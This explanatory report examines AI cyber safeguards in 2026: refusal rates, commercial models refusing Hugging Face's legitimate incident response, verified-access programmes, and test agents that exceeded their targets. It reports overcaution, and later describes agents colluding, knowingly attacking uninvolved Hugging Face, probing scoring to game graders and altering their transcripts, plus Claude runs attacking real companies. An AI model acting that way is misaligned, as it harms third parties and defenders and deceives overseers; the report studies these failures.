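Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's early tests found about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer cyber blocks. Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before. A drop this large probably consists mostly of false positives, because malicious requests are rare, but some of the lost blocks could have been correct, which would mean that more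 harmful requests get through.

If both 60% reductions applied to false positives, Fable 5.2 would have 16% as many as Fable 5. In the example with a million requests, the share of legitimate requests blocked would fall from 5% to 0.8%, and wrong blocks would fall from 49,950 to 7,992. About 89% of all blocks would still fall on legitimate requests.

Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for penetration testing and exploit writing, even from a tester whose client has signed an agreement, and passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need the stronger model for this work to apply for Mythos 5.2.

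## An investigation that AI safeguards blocked: Hugging Face, July 2026

Claude Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with a classifier that blocked more harmless debugging than before. Less than two weeks later, responders at the model-hosting company Hugging Face tried to use Fable and another Claude model to investigate a break-in, but the safeguards blocked much of the work. The intruder was an AI agent. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack during a test, but the responders didn't know that at the time.

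### Detecting the break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an agent got in by using a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the agent collected passwords and access keys and used them to move into several internal groups of machines.

Hugging Face uses a language model for alert triage. A single odd event, such as a login at an unusual hour, is usually harmless. In this case, the system connected several such events, which together revealed the break-in.

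However, the alarm came late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises Hugging Face's second, longer report, in which the company admits that the system had not rated the alerts as serious enough, so nobody understood the full attack while it was running. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a separate post-mortem of the incident, explains in a post for the training organisation SANS that each of the agent's early probes looked too minor to pass on to a human.

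Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem. AI triage did catch the intruder, but the case is weaker evidence for it than the first notice implied.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

The responders now had to work out what the agent had done, including which credentials it had copied and which machines it had changed. An animated replay by Hugging Face counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, in about 6,280 groups. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a link-blog entry that quotes the second report, gives the exact times of the first and last actions, which are about 108 hours apart. The agent therefore averaged nearly three actions a minute.

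An analyst reading one action a minute would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, to read the whole log. Most of the actions had failed, so much of the work was finding the few that mattered.

The responders first gave the material to leading models from commercial providers. The material contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the software that the agent used to control machines. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face puts it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to noze, the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

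The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a month-old open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran a compressed version, which needs less memory, on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to decode the intruder's code, list the credentials it had touched, rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face reports that AI agents did in hours what would usually take days.

That estimate compares AI-assisted analysis with analysis by hand, so it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 did the job better or worse than Claude would have without the blocks. The analysis also didn't settle whether the machines held real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Lee writes that the agent had scattered code from its test across the machines, and that responders couldn't tell this code from real rootkits. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean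 copies.

### What the company disclosed, and when

Hugging Face published the second report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It named the models that had refused, as Forlini (2026) reported two days later in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

| | Notice of 16 July | Timeline of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | An AI agent, model unknown | An agent driven by OpenAI models |
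| Recorded actions | More than 17,000 | About 17,600 |
| Models that refused | Commercial models, not named | Claude Opus and Fable |
| Extent of the refusals | Safeguards blocked the requests | The models "refused a large part of that work" |
| Fallback | GLM-5.2 | A compressed version of GLM-5.2 |

The notice reads as if the commercial models were useless, but "a large part" means they did some of the work. Neither wording gives the share of requests that got through.

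Anthropic's list of cyber uses counts taking malware apart as benign, so by that standard at least some of the refusals were mistakes rather than deliberate policy. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 can't have helped much, since the responders had trouble with Opus as well.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends the cautious first notice because Hugging Face was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. But readers who saw only that notice couldn't tell which company's safeguards had blocked the investigation.

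### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face did not say in its notice how long the delay lasted, but the blocked requests, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the first analysis took about three days at most. The company published the notice on Thursday 16 July, wrote that it had detected the break-in earlier that week, and already described what the team had learned with GLM-5.2. The delay itself was probably much shorter, since running open-weight models is part of Hugging Face's business.

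The delay probably didn't give the agent more time inside, either. The responders analysed the full log, which suggests the attack had already ended. But until they knew which credentials the agent had copied, they couldn't be sure they had cancelled all of them. If the agent had still been active, the delay could have done much more harm.

Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the log and the credentials in it on Hugging Face's machines. This protection was incomplete, because the blocked requests must already have sent some of the attack material to the providers.

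Hugging Face wrote that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned. That feedback may have helped Fable 5.1's filter recognise incident response better, but Anthropic was also trying to reduce false positives generally.

### The "safety penalty"

Many security professionals saw the refusals as a warning. David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, made the fullest argument for this view in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026). Bianco notes that most security teams can't afford to build and run a leading model, so they rent one from one of a few providers. The providers design their safeguards to protect the general public. When those safeguards block legitimate security work, an analyst has to do it by hand, and Bianco calls this extra work the safety penalty.

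Attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose an open-weight model that rarely refuses, or remove a model's safety training. Bianco thinks the penalty used to be worth accepting because closed models were far ahead. But open-weight models have mostly caught up in reasoning, while the newest closed models have stricter safeguards. Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse, and either keep a fallback or use a model that doesn't refuse. The aim is "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation, not its provider, decides what its AI may do.

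A team that follows this advice needs to look beyond the refusal rate per step, because even a low rate can stop most investigations. Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to investigate a break-in and stops at the first block. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, the agent has only a 13% chance of finishing. Real blocks probably cluster around the steps that involve hostile code, so a good test would run the agent on the complete log of an old incident and record where it stops.

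Open-weight models have caught up with closed ones more on some tasks than on others. Fortune (2026) cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI rated its cyber skills closer to those of the older Opus 4.6, and open models still trailed the best closed ones in exploit writing. Reading logs and decoding malware take different skills from writing exploits, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that GLM-5.2 was good enough at them for one large investigation.

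If the gap really has closed, that also limits the penalty, because a defender with an equally good fallback loses only the time it takes to switch. Only defenders who have no fallback, or whose fallback can't do the task, suffer a lasting loss.

Bianco's claim that attackers avoid safeguards is partly right. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from late September and succeeded at about 100 companies. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek models and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop the campaign. But the hacker paid for a closed model even though open ones were available, so blocking attackers' requests can still make some attacks harder or more expensive.

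The agent that attacked Hugging Face came from an OpenAI test, not from a criminal who had chosen an unrestricted model. Lee notes that OpenAI was running its models with reduced cyber refusals for the test. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the case also supports using safeguards, even though they blocked the investigation.

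### Objections to relying on open-weight models

Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than Bianco. It advised defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model that they can run themselves, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider that can't tell responders from attackers may be right to block both, so responders should have another tool ready.

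Critics of open weights object that attackers can use the same fallback. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that attackers can use open models that are about as capable as closed ones and cost less, though the open models may be harder to set up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that open models could lead to widespread and devastating cyber attacks and said that governments may need to restrict these models.

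This objection is relevant to whether developers should release the next powerful model. It is much less relevant to whether a hospital should keep a copy of GLM-5.2, because attackers already have the model and will keep it whatever the hospital decides. The people making the larger argument also have commercial interests in it. Anthropic sells closed models, while Hugging Face's business depends on people using open ones.

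A more practical difficulty is that few organisations could do what Hugging Face did. Bianco concedes this, noting that the company hosts open-weight models for a living and had the expertise to switch at short notice, so organisations without that expertise would find the advice harder to follow even though they need it more.

*Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's website, tries to make self-hosting easier for company security teams. One reader of the incident notice asked whether smaller companies were helpless without a top-end server, and another replied that four Nvidia Sparks, desktop-sized computers, could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this work. Even if that is true, somebody on the team still has to know how to set the system up and check its answers.

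Smaller organisations could instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, or hire an incident response firm that already runs one. Renting would avoid the original provider's filters, but the organisations would again be sending the attack logs and any stolen credentials to an outsider.

Verified access is another option. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes offering approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adapted to authorised security work. For an organisation without AI specialists, this is probably more realistic than running a model in-house.

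Lee prefers a fallback model, writing, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This is a strong objection to applying for access during a break-in, but a weaker one if the organisation already has approval and has tried the model on its own logs. Even then, approval may not cover every request, and the provider could have an outage or have to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

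Lee helped to write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which also recommends general measures such as replacing credentials in bulk and rebuilding machines from clean copies. These measures work even if an AI model refuses to help. A company that can replace every credential quickly has less need to find out which ones the intruder copied, so a refusal does it less harm.

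### OpenCode, October 2026

A second company suffered a similar attack three months later. On the night of 16 October, an intruder got into an old system at OpenCode, which makes a widely used AI coding agent. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed keys that customers had stored in OpenCode Console, a service teams use to share access to AI models. Anyone with such a key can use the models at the owner's expense until the owner cancels the key.

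OpenCode emailed the affected customers the next morning and told them to replace their keys. They made up 1.4% of Console's users. OpenCode as a whole has roughly 13 million users a month, but that figure can't be used to work out how many customers were affected. Some customers reported unauthorised charges, in one case $1,700. On 18 October the co-founder Dax Raad wrote that attackers had been trying to get into the company's systems non-stop for 48 hours.

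Posts on social media claimed that commercial models had refused to help OpenCode's defenders until the team got verified access. The press evidence for this is much weaker than for Hugging Face. In the October article, Forlini writes that "the same thing happened" at OpenCode, right after describing a closed model's refusal to help Hugging Face and the company's switch to GLM-5.2. That placement suggests a refusal, but the next sentences are about the attack and the customers' losses, so the phrase may mean only that an AI agent had attacked another company.

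*OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company's email and public statements but does not mention refusals. A refusal at OpenCode is therefore plausible but poorly documented, and the detail about verified access is even less certain.

If the posts are accurate, OpenCode is in one way the more worrying case, because its defenders lost time while the attackers were still trying to get in. The case would also be evidence that verified access works, since the models helped once the provider knew who was asking, though the team would have been better off with that approval before the attack.

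### How common such refusals are

One well-documented case and one doubtful one show that safeguards can obstruct a real investigation, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the share of refusals that become public is unknown. Suppose 1,000 companies use commercial models to investigate break-ins. There would be two known cases if the models refused 100 companies (10%) and 2% of those went public, or if the models refused only two companies (0.2%) and both went public.

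The known cases are also unusual because both companies work in AI. They were more likely than a hospital or a factory to use language models in an investigation and to attract press coverage when something went wrong. Hugging Face also had a commercial reason to mention that an open-weight model had succeeded where closed ones failed. These factors could make refusals seem more common than they are.

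Other biases work in the opposite direction. Many companies keep break-ins private, and those that publish an account may leave out the tools that failed. Refusals that an agent fails to report also go uncounted.

A refusal rate can be calculated from the study of student defenders, but the models tested date from 2024 and the students typed single questions. For a useful estimate for current models, incident response firms would need to publish how many investigations they ran with each model, how many of those a refusal interrupted, and how long the work then took.

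## Programmes that verify defenders: OpenAI Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Hugging Face's staff had permission to investigate their own machines, but the companies whose models they used couldn't tell that from the requests. In a verified access programme, an AI developer checks who its users are and what work they do, and loosens its cyber safeguards for those it approves. OpenAI's programme is Daybreak and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program.

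### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

In February 2026 OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Users who proved their identity got fewer refusals. According to Willison (2026), the check required a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme.

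OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published on 14 April, announced more tiers and a model for the highest ones, GPT-5.4-Cyber. The model was a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, and it could also analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but at first gave the new model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported that individuals could verify themselves on a website, while companies applied through an OpenAI representative.

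In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how responses differed between access levels. GPT-5.5 refused to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw under default access, but wrote one under trusted access. It refused a second request, to run the exploit against a live website, even under trusted access. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber responded to that request by preparing the attack and trying it on a local test service. The request included no evidence that the website's owner had agreed to the test, so the account's approval was the only sign that the request was legitimate.

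OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders general-purpose models without the separate cyber filters, and Daybreak Red added models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

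Blue made almost no difference here because Sol itself had learned to refuse such requests. Saebo and colleagues had attributed nearly all refusals by closed models to filters, but when a filter blocks a request first, we can't see whether the model would have refused it too. The test also covers only the most sensitive work. Blue is meant for tasks such as malware analysis and incident response, where it could make a much larger difference.

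Since August, Blue has not loosened the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models. According to OpenAI's help page, GPT-6 Sol refuses less under Blue, but GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards. Loosening them requires Red access, which individuals can't apply for. An independent researcher with Blue access therefore has to choose between the latest general model and one that refuses less. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, even for users with Red access.

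### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's programme used to have a single level of access, free to professionals whose legitimate work with Opus and Sonnet models had triggered the cyber safeguards. In October Anthropic replaced that level with three tiers, all of which include the stronger Mythos models. Higher tiers permit riskier work with the same models, whereas OpenAI's tiers also determine which models a customer can use.

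The table compares the conditions that Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Main evidence | User cap | Review target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use, other trust checks | None published | None published |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Advanced security tests, vulnerability research | Organisations | Organisation's identity, security abilities and intended use | None published | None published |
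| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Identity, description of work, account security | No default cap | Two days |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | The above, plus proof of professional security work and stricter controls | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
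| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques | Organisations | The above, plus authority to test such systems and a need for more access | 25 | None |

To get Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must also declare that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the model) at least every seven days.

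Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant does this work professionally. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. Applicants must also declare that they use company-controlled devices and run background checks.

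Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids or the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Running a power company isn't enough to qualify, because most defensive work at such companies fits within Defense Access.

The two upper caps count every administrator as a user. If an organisation exceeds its cap in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access until the organisation removes someone. The caps limit how many people could leak or misuse the access, but adding one person by mistake could cut off a whole team in the middle of a job.

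Anthropic retains the data of everyone in its programme, except some exempt organisations, so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI's approval doesn't include zero data retention, so customers have to arrange that separately. Retention is awkward for defenders, whose prompts may contain stolen passwords or details of unpatched flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

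In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. For some of these, the owner's consent makes no difference. For example, Claude won't help even an approved shop flood its own website with traffic, though the shop might reasonably want to test whether the site would survive. Such a flood can also disrupt networks whose owners did not consent.

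Both companies limit their ordinary programmes to internal work, so a security firm needs another arrangement to serve clients. Anthropic can approve a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude and the client receives only the finished work. Anthropic considers this less risky because a client who receives a patch can't redirect the model to write an exploit. OpenAI has a partner programme for the same purpose. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) lists IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the companies that can build OpenAI's models into their products and services.

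### What each kind of evidence proves

If someone asks a model to break into a hospital's booking system as a test, a sentence in the prompt claiming permission is the weakest evidence that they have it. In the study of student defenders, such claims were even associated with more refusals.

A verified identity shows that a particular person opened the account. This makes misuse riskier for that person, because the company can give the police a name, but a criminal with a clean record and a genuine passport would also pass the check. Professional standing is harder to fake because a certificate or a record of published findings takes time to earn. A tester who misuses the access could also lose their career. But professional standing doesn't prevent a certified tester from attacking a hospital that never hired them.

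Checks of identity and standing cover the person who applied, who may not be the person using the account today. Hardware keys and short-lived credentials make it harder for someone else to log in, so the current user is more likely to be the person who was checked, though these controls give no further evidence of what that user intends.

Only the hospital's consent shows that this particular test is allowed, yet the companies check that consent least. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and makes users responsible for complying. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A small testing firm may submit a redacted contract, which shows that it has had a client but doesn't show that the current target has consented.

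Anthropic comes closest to checking consent in Specialized Access, where applicants have to show that they are allowed to test the type of system involved. But Anthropic checks this at admission, before the user has chosen most of the targets. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope researchers set, but researchers could set a false scope.

Some checks that a user controls a target are technically easy. Companies that issue security certificates for websites ask applicants to place a code on the site to show that they control it. An AI company could do the same before a model attacked a public website, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists this among its requirements. An intruder who already controlled the site would pass the check, and it wouldn't work for a program running on an isolated machine. It also wouldn't show which kinds of attack the owner had agreed to. For that,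 the AI company would need a signed agreement from the owner that names the systems, the permitted actions and the dates.

OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access required more confidence about the user, the target and whether the work was authorised. The programmes have since added many checks on the user. They still rely mainly on users to be truthful about the target and the authorisation, under threat of losing access.

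### How evidence changes the risk

The value of a signal depends on how much more often defenders have it than attackers do. Suppose a model receives 100,000 identical requests, 1% of them from attackers. Suppose also that 90% of attackers claim permission in the prompt but only 30% of defenders do, because most defenders don't think to mention it. Finally, suppose that 50% of defenders and 0.5% of attackers have a verified credential.

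| Evidence with the request | Attackers | Defenders | Chance that the request is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not considered | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Claim of permission | 900 | 29,700 | 2.9% |
| Verified credential | 5 | 49,500 | 0.01% |
| No verified credential | 995 | 49,500 | 2.0% |

A claim of permission nearly triples the chance of harm, from 1% to about 2.9% (900 in 30,600). The credential cuts it to about 0.01% (5 in 49,505). If attackers and defenders claimed permission equally often, the claim would leave the chance at 1%.

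In the Fable 5 example, a wrongful block costs $10 and answering an attacker costs $10,000, so the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. It would block the request with no evidence and the one with only a claim. It should answer a user with a credential, because answering adds about $1 of expected damage and blocking costs about $10.

If answering an attacker would add more than $99,000 of damage, the developer should block the request even from a user with this credential. Both companies therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence for more dangerous work.

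The credential also affects people who don't have one. Their requests now have a 2% chance of being harmful, double the original figure, even though their behaviour hasn't changed. If 90% of defenders had credentials, the figure for everyone else would rise to about 9%. A developer might then tighten the public safeguards, which would be hardest on defenders who can't get verified.

### Stolen and shared accounts

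A thief who takes over a verified account gets all the evidence attached to it. If 5% of attackers had a credential instead of 0.5%, a request from someone with a credential would have about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, which is roughly where the developer in the example should start blocking. The account may also give the thief access to a model that answers requests that would be refused from an ordinary account, so each false negative does more harm.

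Both companies have therefore made accounts harder to steal. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through an API must also connect from an approved internet address. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two upper tiers and will extend this requirement to Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

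Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access on the same date. This closes a serious gap, because a key that works for seven days gives an attacker more time than the whole recorded attack on Hugging Face took, which was four and a half days.

Even with better logins, an approved employee can still share or misuse access. This is harder to control on Anthropic's cheaper Team plan, where approval covers every user. Larger customers can limit access to particular roles or workspaces, and OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it. An opinion piece in TechRadar argues that buyers should also find out which contractors and support staff can reach the model, and make sure that access can be cut off quickly.

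TechRadar also recommends that a separate system with fixed rules, not the model, decide which actions the model may take. A hospital could use such a system to let its agent attack only a test server, which would stop an honest employee's agent from attacking the wrong machine. A thief using the hospital's account from outside could use the model without this system, so the AI company would still need to do its own monitoring.

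### Applying during a break-in

Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is quick for an identity check but slow for a company under attack. Two days was nearly half the length of the intrusion at Hugging Face. An applicant who chooses the wrong account type may be rejected and have to wait seven days before reapplying. After approval, customers who use Claude through a cloud provider wait about five more business days for Mythos.

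Incident response falls under Defense Access, so a company investigating a break-in doesn't need the two-week review for Red Team Access. Organisations that apply for a higher tier and qualify for a lower one can use the lower tier while they wait. They can also apply before an incident occurs.

A small company may not have done this. If it hires an incident response firm, the firm needs its own tier and also Anthropic's approval to work on clients' systems. Anthropic aims to finish that extra review in about a week, so the firm has to get approval before a client calls.

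### Small and foreign defenders

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) objects that vetted access protects companies that can pay for compliance but leaves out the open-source projects they depend on. This is too strong for the programmes as a whole, because individual maintainers can apply for Blue and for Defense Access, and Anthropic accepts applicants on its ordinary paid plans.

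The objection is much stronger against the upper tiers. A lone researcher can't apply for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access, however good their record, although OpenAI notes that some individuals may have Red access as an exception. A small firm has to pay for certifications, background checks and managed devices before it can use the model for the same work as a large competitor. These requirements reduce theft and misuse, so dropping them for small applicants would be risky. But they also favour applicants who can afford them and handle the paperwork, which is an imperfect sign of honesty.

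OpenAI's main reply is to subsidise defenders with few resources. In September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for them. The priority groups include water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI aims for defenders to use all of the money within six months. A week later, *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced that OpenAI would approve every verified US government body for Blue, at half the standard price.

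The subsidy could help a water company that would otherwise have no access to a strong model. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products. This credit costs OpenAI less than its face value, and recipients may become paying customers when it runs out. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that these organisations lack staff and time as well as money. Credits pay for finding flaws, but someone still has to review and install the repairs, which was the slow step in Project Glasswing. The training and technical support may therefore be more valuable than the credits.

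Defenders outside the US get fewer benefits. OpenAI planned to extend the subsidy to partner countries within weeks of the announcement, but only American governments get the discount and automatic approval. Neither company's rules restrict its programme to Americans, and Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards. However, Anthropic's examples of accreditations include British and American government schemes, which testers elsewhere are less likely to have.

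A government can also cut off access. Secure ISS, a security vendor addressing Australian businesses, warns that teams outside the US are the ones who lose access when a model becomes restricted. After the US order in June shut down Mythos 5, a group of American organisations got it back days before foreign users could. An Australian hospital would have lost access under that order even if it had passed Anthropic's checks, but it could have switched to a fallback model on its own machines.

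### Companies as gatekeepers

These programmes give two private companies a large say in which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in April, when it wrote that it didn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria that it would increasingly automate.

OpenAI's current rules leave room for judgment. They consider an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which favours well-known companies and is hard for an outsider to assess. In its April cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI (2026) argued for broad defensive use of cyber-capable AI rather than limiting it to a very small number of partners, but seven months later it released GPT-6 Cyber to only a small group.

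Anthropic publishes more specific evidence requirements than OpenAI and prefers proof it can check in public registries, which makes its decisions more predictable. But it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Its published remedy for rejected applicants is to reapply after a week.

Both companies also sell security products. A rival that builds a code scanner on Claude needs approval for each product from Anthropic, which sells Claude Security. There is no evidence that either company has turned down an applicant to protect its sales, but a firm that lost access would have reason to wonder whether that was why. An independent appeals body could settle that question.

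The Next Web makes a related criticism of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The framework governs how capable a model may be before OpenAI adds protections, but not who gets access to it. Outside tests don't cover decisions about applicants either. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK's AISI to evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards.

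Letting a government decide which defenders to verify would bring other problems, as the order against Fable 5 showed. A government could also exclude foreign defenders altogether. With two competing programmes, a defender rejected by one company can apply to the other or use an open-weight model, so a wrong decision does less damage than it would with a single gatekeeper. This protection is weaker for exploit development, where the best closed models are still well ahead of open-weight ones.

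### Refusals after approval

Approval reduces refusals but doesn't end them. Anthropic warns that its models and filters may still block permitted work in every tier. OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even with Red access, and asks users to report defensive requests that it blocks unexpectedly. In August, Axios reported that many defenders had high refusal rates with leading models.

Some blocks have simple causes, such as an administrator who hasn't turned on access, while others come from the model's training. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model for approved users, completed only about 57% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. After researchers complained about persistent refusals, OpenAI raised the completion rate to 95.0% with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

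A completion rate doesn't measure false positives, because it doesn't show which requests a model should have refused. In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a tool to bypass a Mac's protection of saved browser data, while three other versions refused. A penetration tester might need that tool, but a thief would also want it. Completing the request is an improvement only if OpenAI has admitted the right people and they use the tool on systems whose owners have agreed to it.

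Neither company has published how many accounts it has suspended for misuse, how many applications it has rejected, or how often its safeguards wrongly block approved users. OpenAI reports that it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September. Even if none had misused their access, that would be weak evidence that misuse is extremely rare. If 0.15% of approved organisations misused their access, a group of 2,000 would still contain no misusers about 5% of the time. The uncertainty is larger in practice because monitoring can miss misuse, and an attacker with a stolen account has an incentive to make the work look like an ordinary penetration test.

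## Security agents that went beyond their permitted targets

Identity checks help a developer decide whom to trust with a model that does attack work, but an agent working for an honest user can still attack a machine it has no permission to touch. During capability tests in 2026, agents repeatedly got into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The developers had reduced the models' cyber safeguards, much as they do for approved defenders.

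### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, AI agents working on ExploitGym tasks broke into Hugging Face, which was not one of their targets. They had no direct internet access in the test. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, and had reduced their refusals to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026).

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR describes agents that recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and took part anyway.

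Some of the flaws in ExploitGym can't be turned into a working exploit, and the trouble usually began with agents given one of these impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

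OpenAI first said the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret flag for any task, but they believed the scoring program would reject a flag unless they had captured it through the assigned flaw. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have cheated without touching Hugging Face. METR's account of the motive is uncertain because its researchers relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

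The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors saw, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated graders, not human reviewers. Even so, these attempts are a bad sign for defenders, because clients read a security agent's log to check whether it stayed within scope.

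OpenAI's staff missed several chances to intervene. On 27 June an alert led them to an ExploitGym test in which agents were probing the internal network, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. By 5 July agents had caused an outage and OpenAI had taken the affected system offline. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were inside Hugging Face four days later. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its notice.

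### Four incidents with Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes three cases found among 141,006 test runs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published on 9 September, adds a fourth case, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

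In all four cases, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the test environment, which the security company Irregular had built. The prompt also didn't specify which systems Claude could attack. The four cases included seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

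| Model | What it did | How it responded to its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four separate runs | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target |
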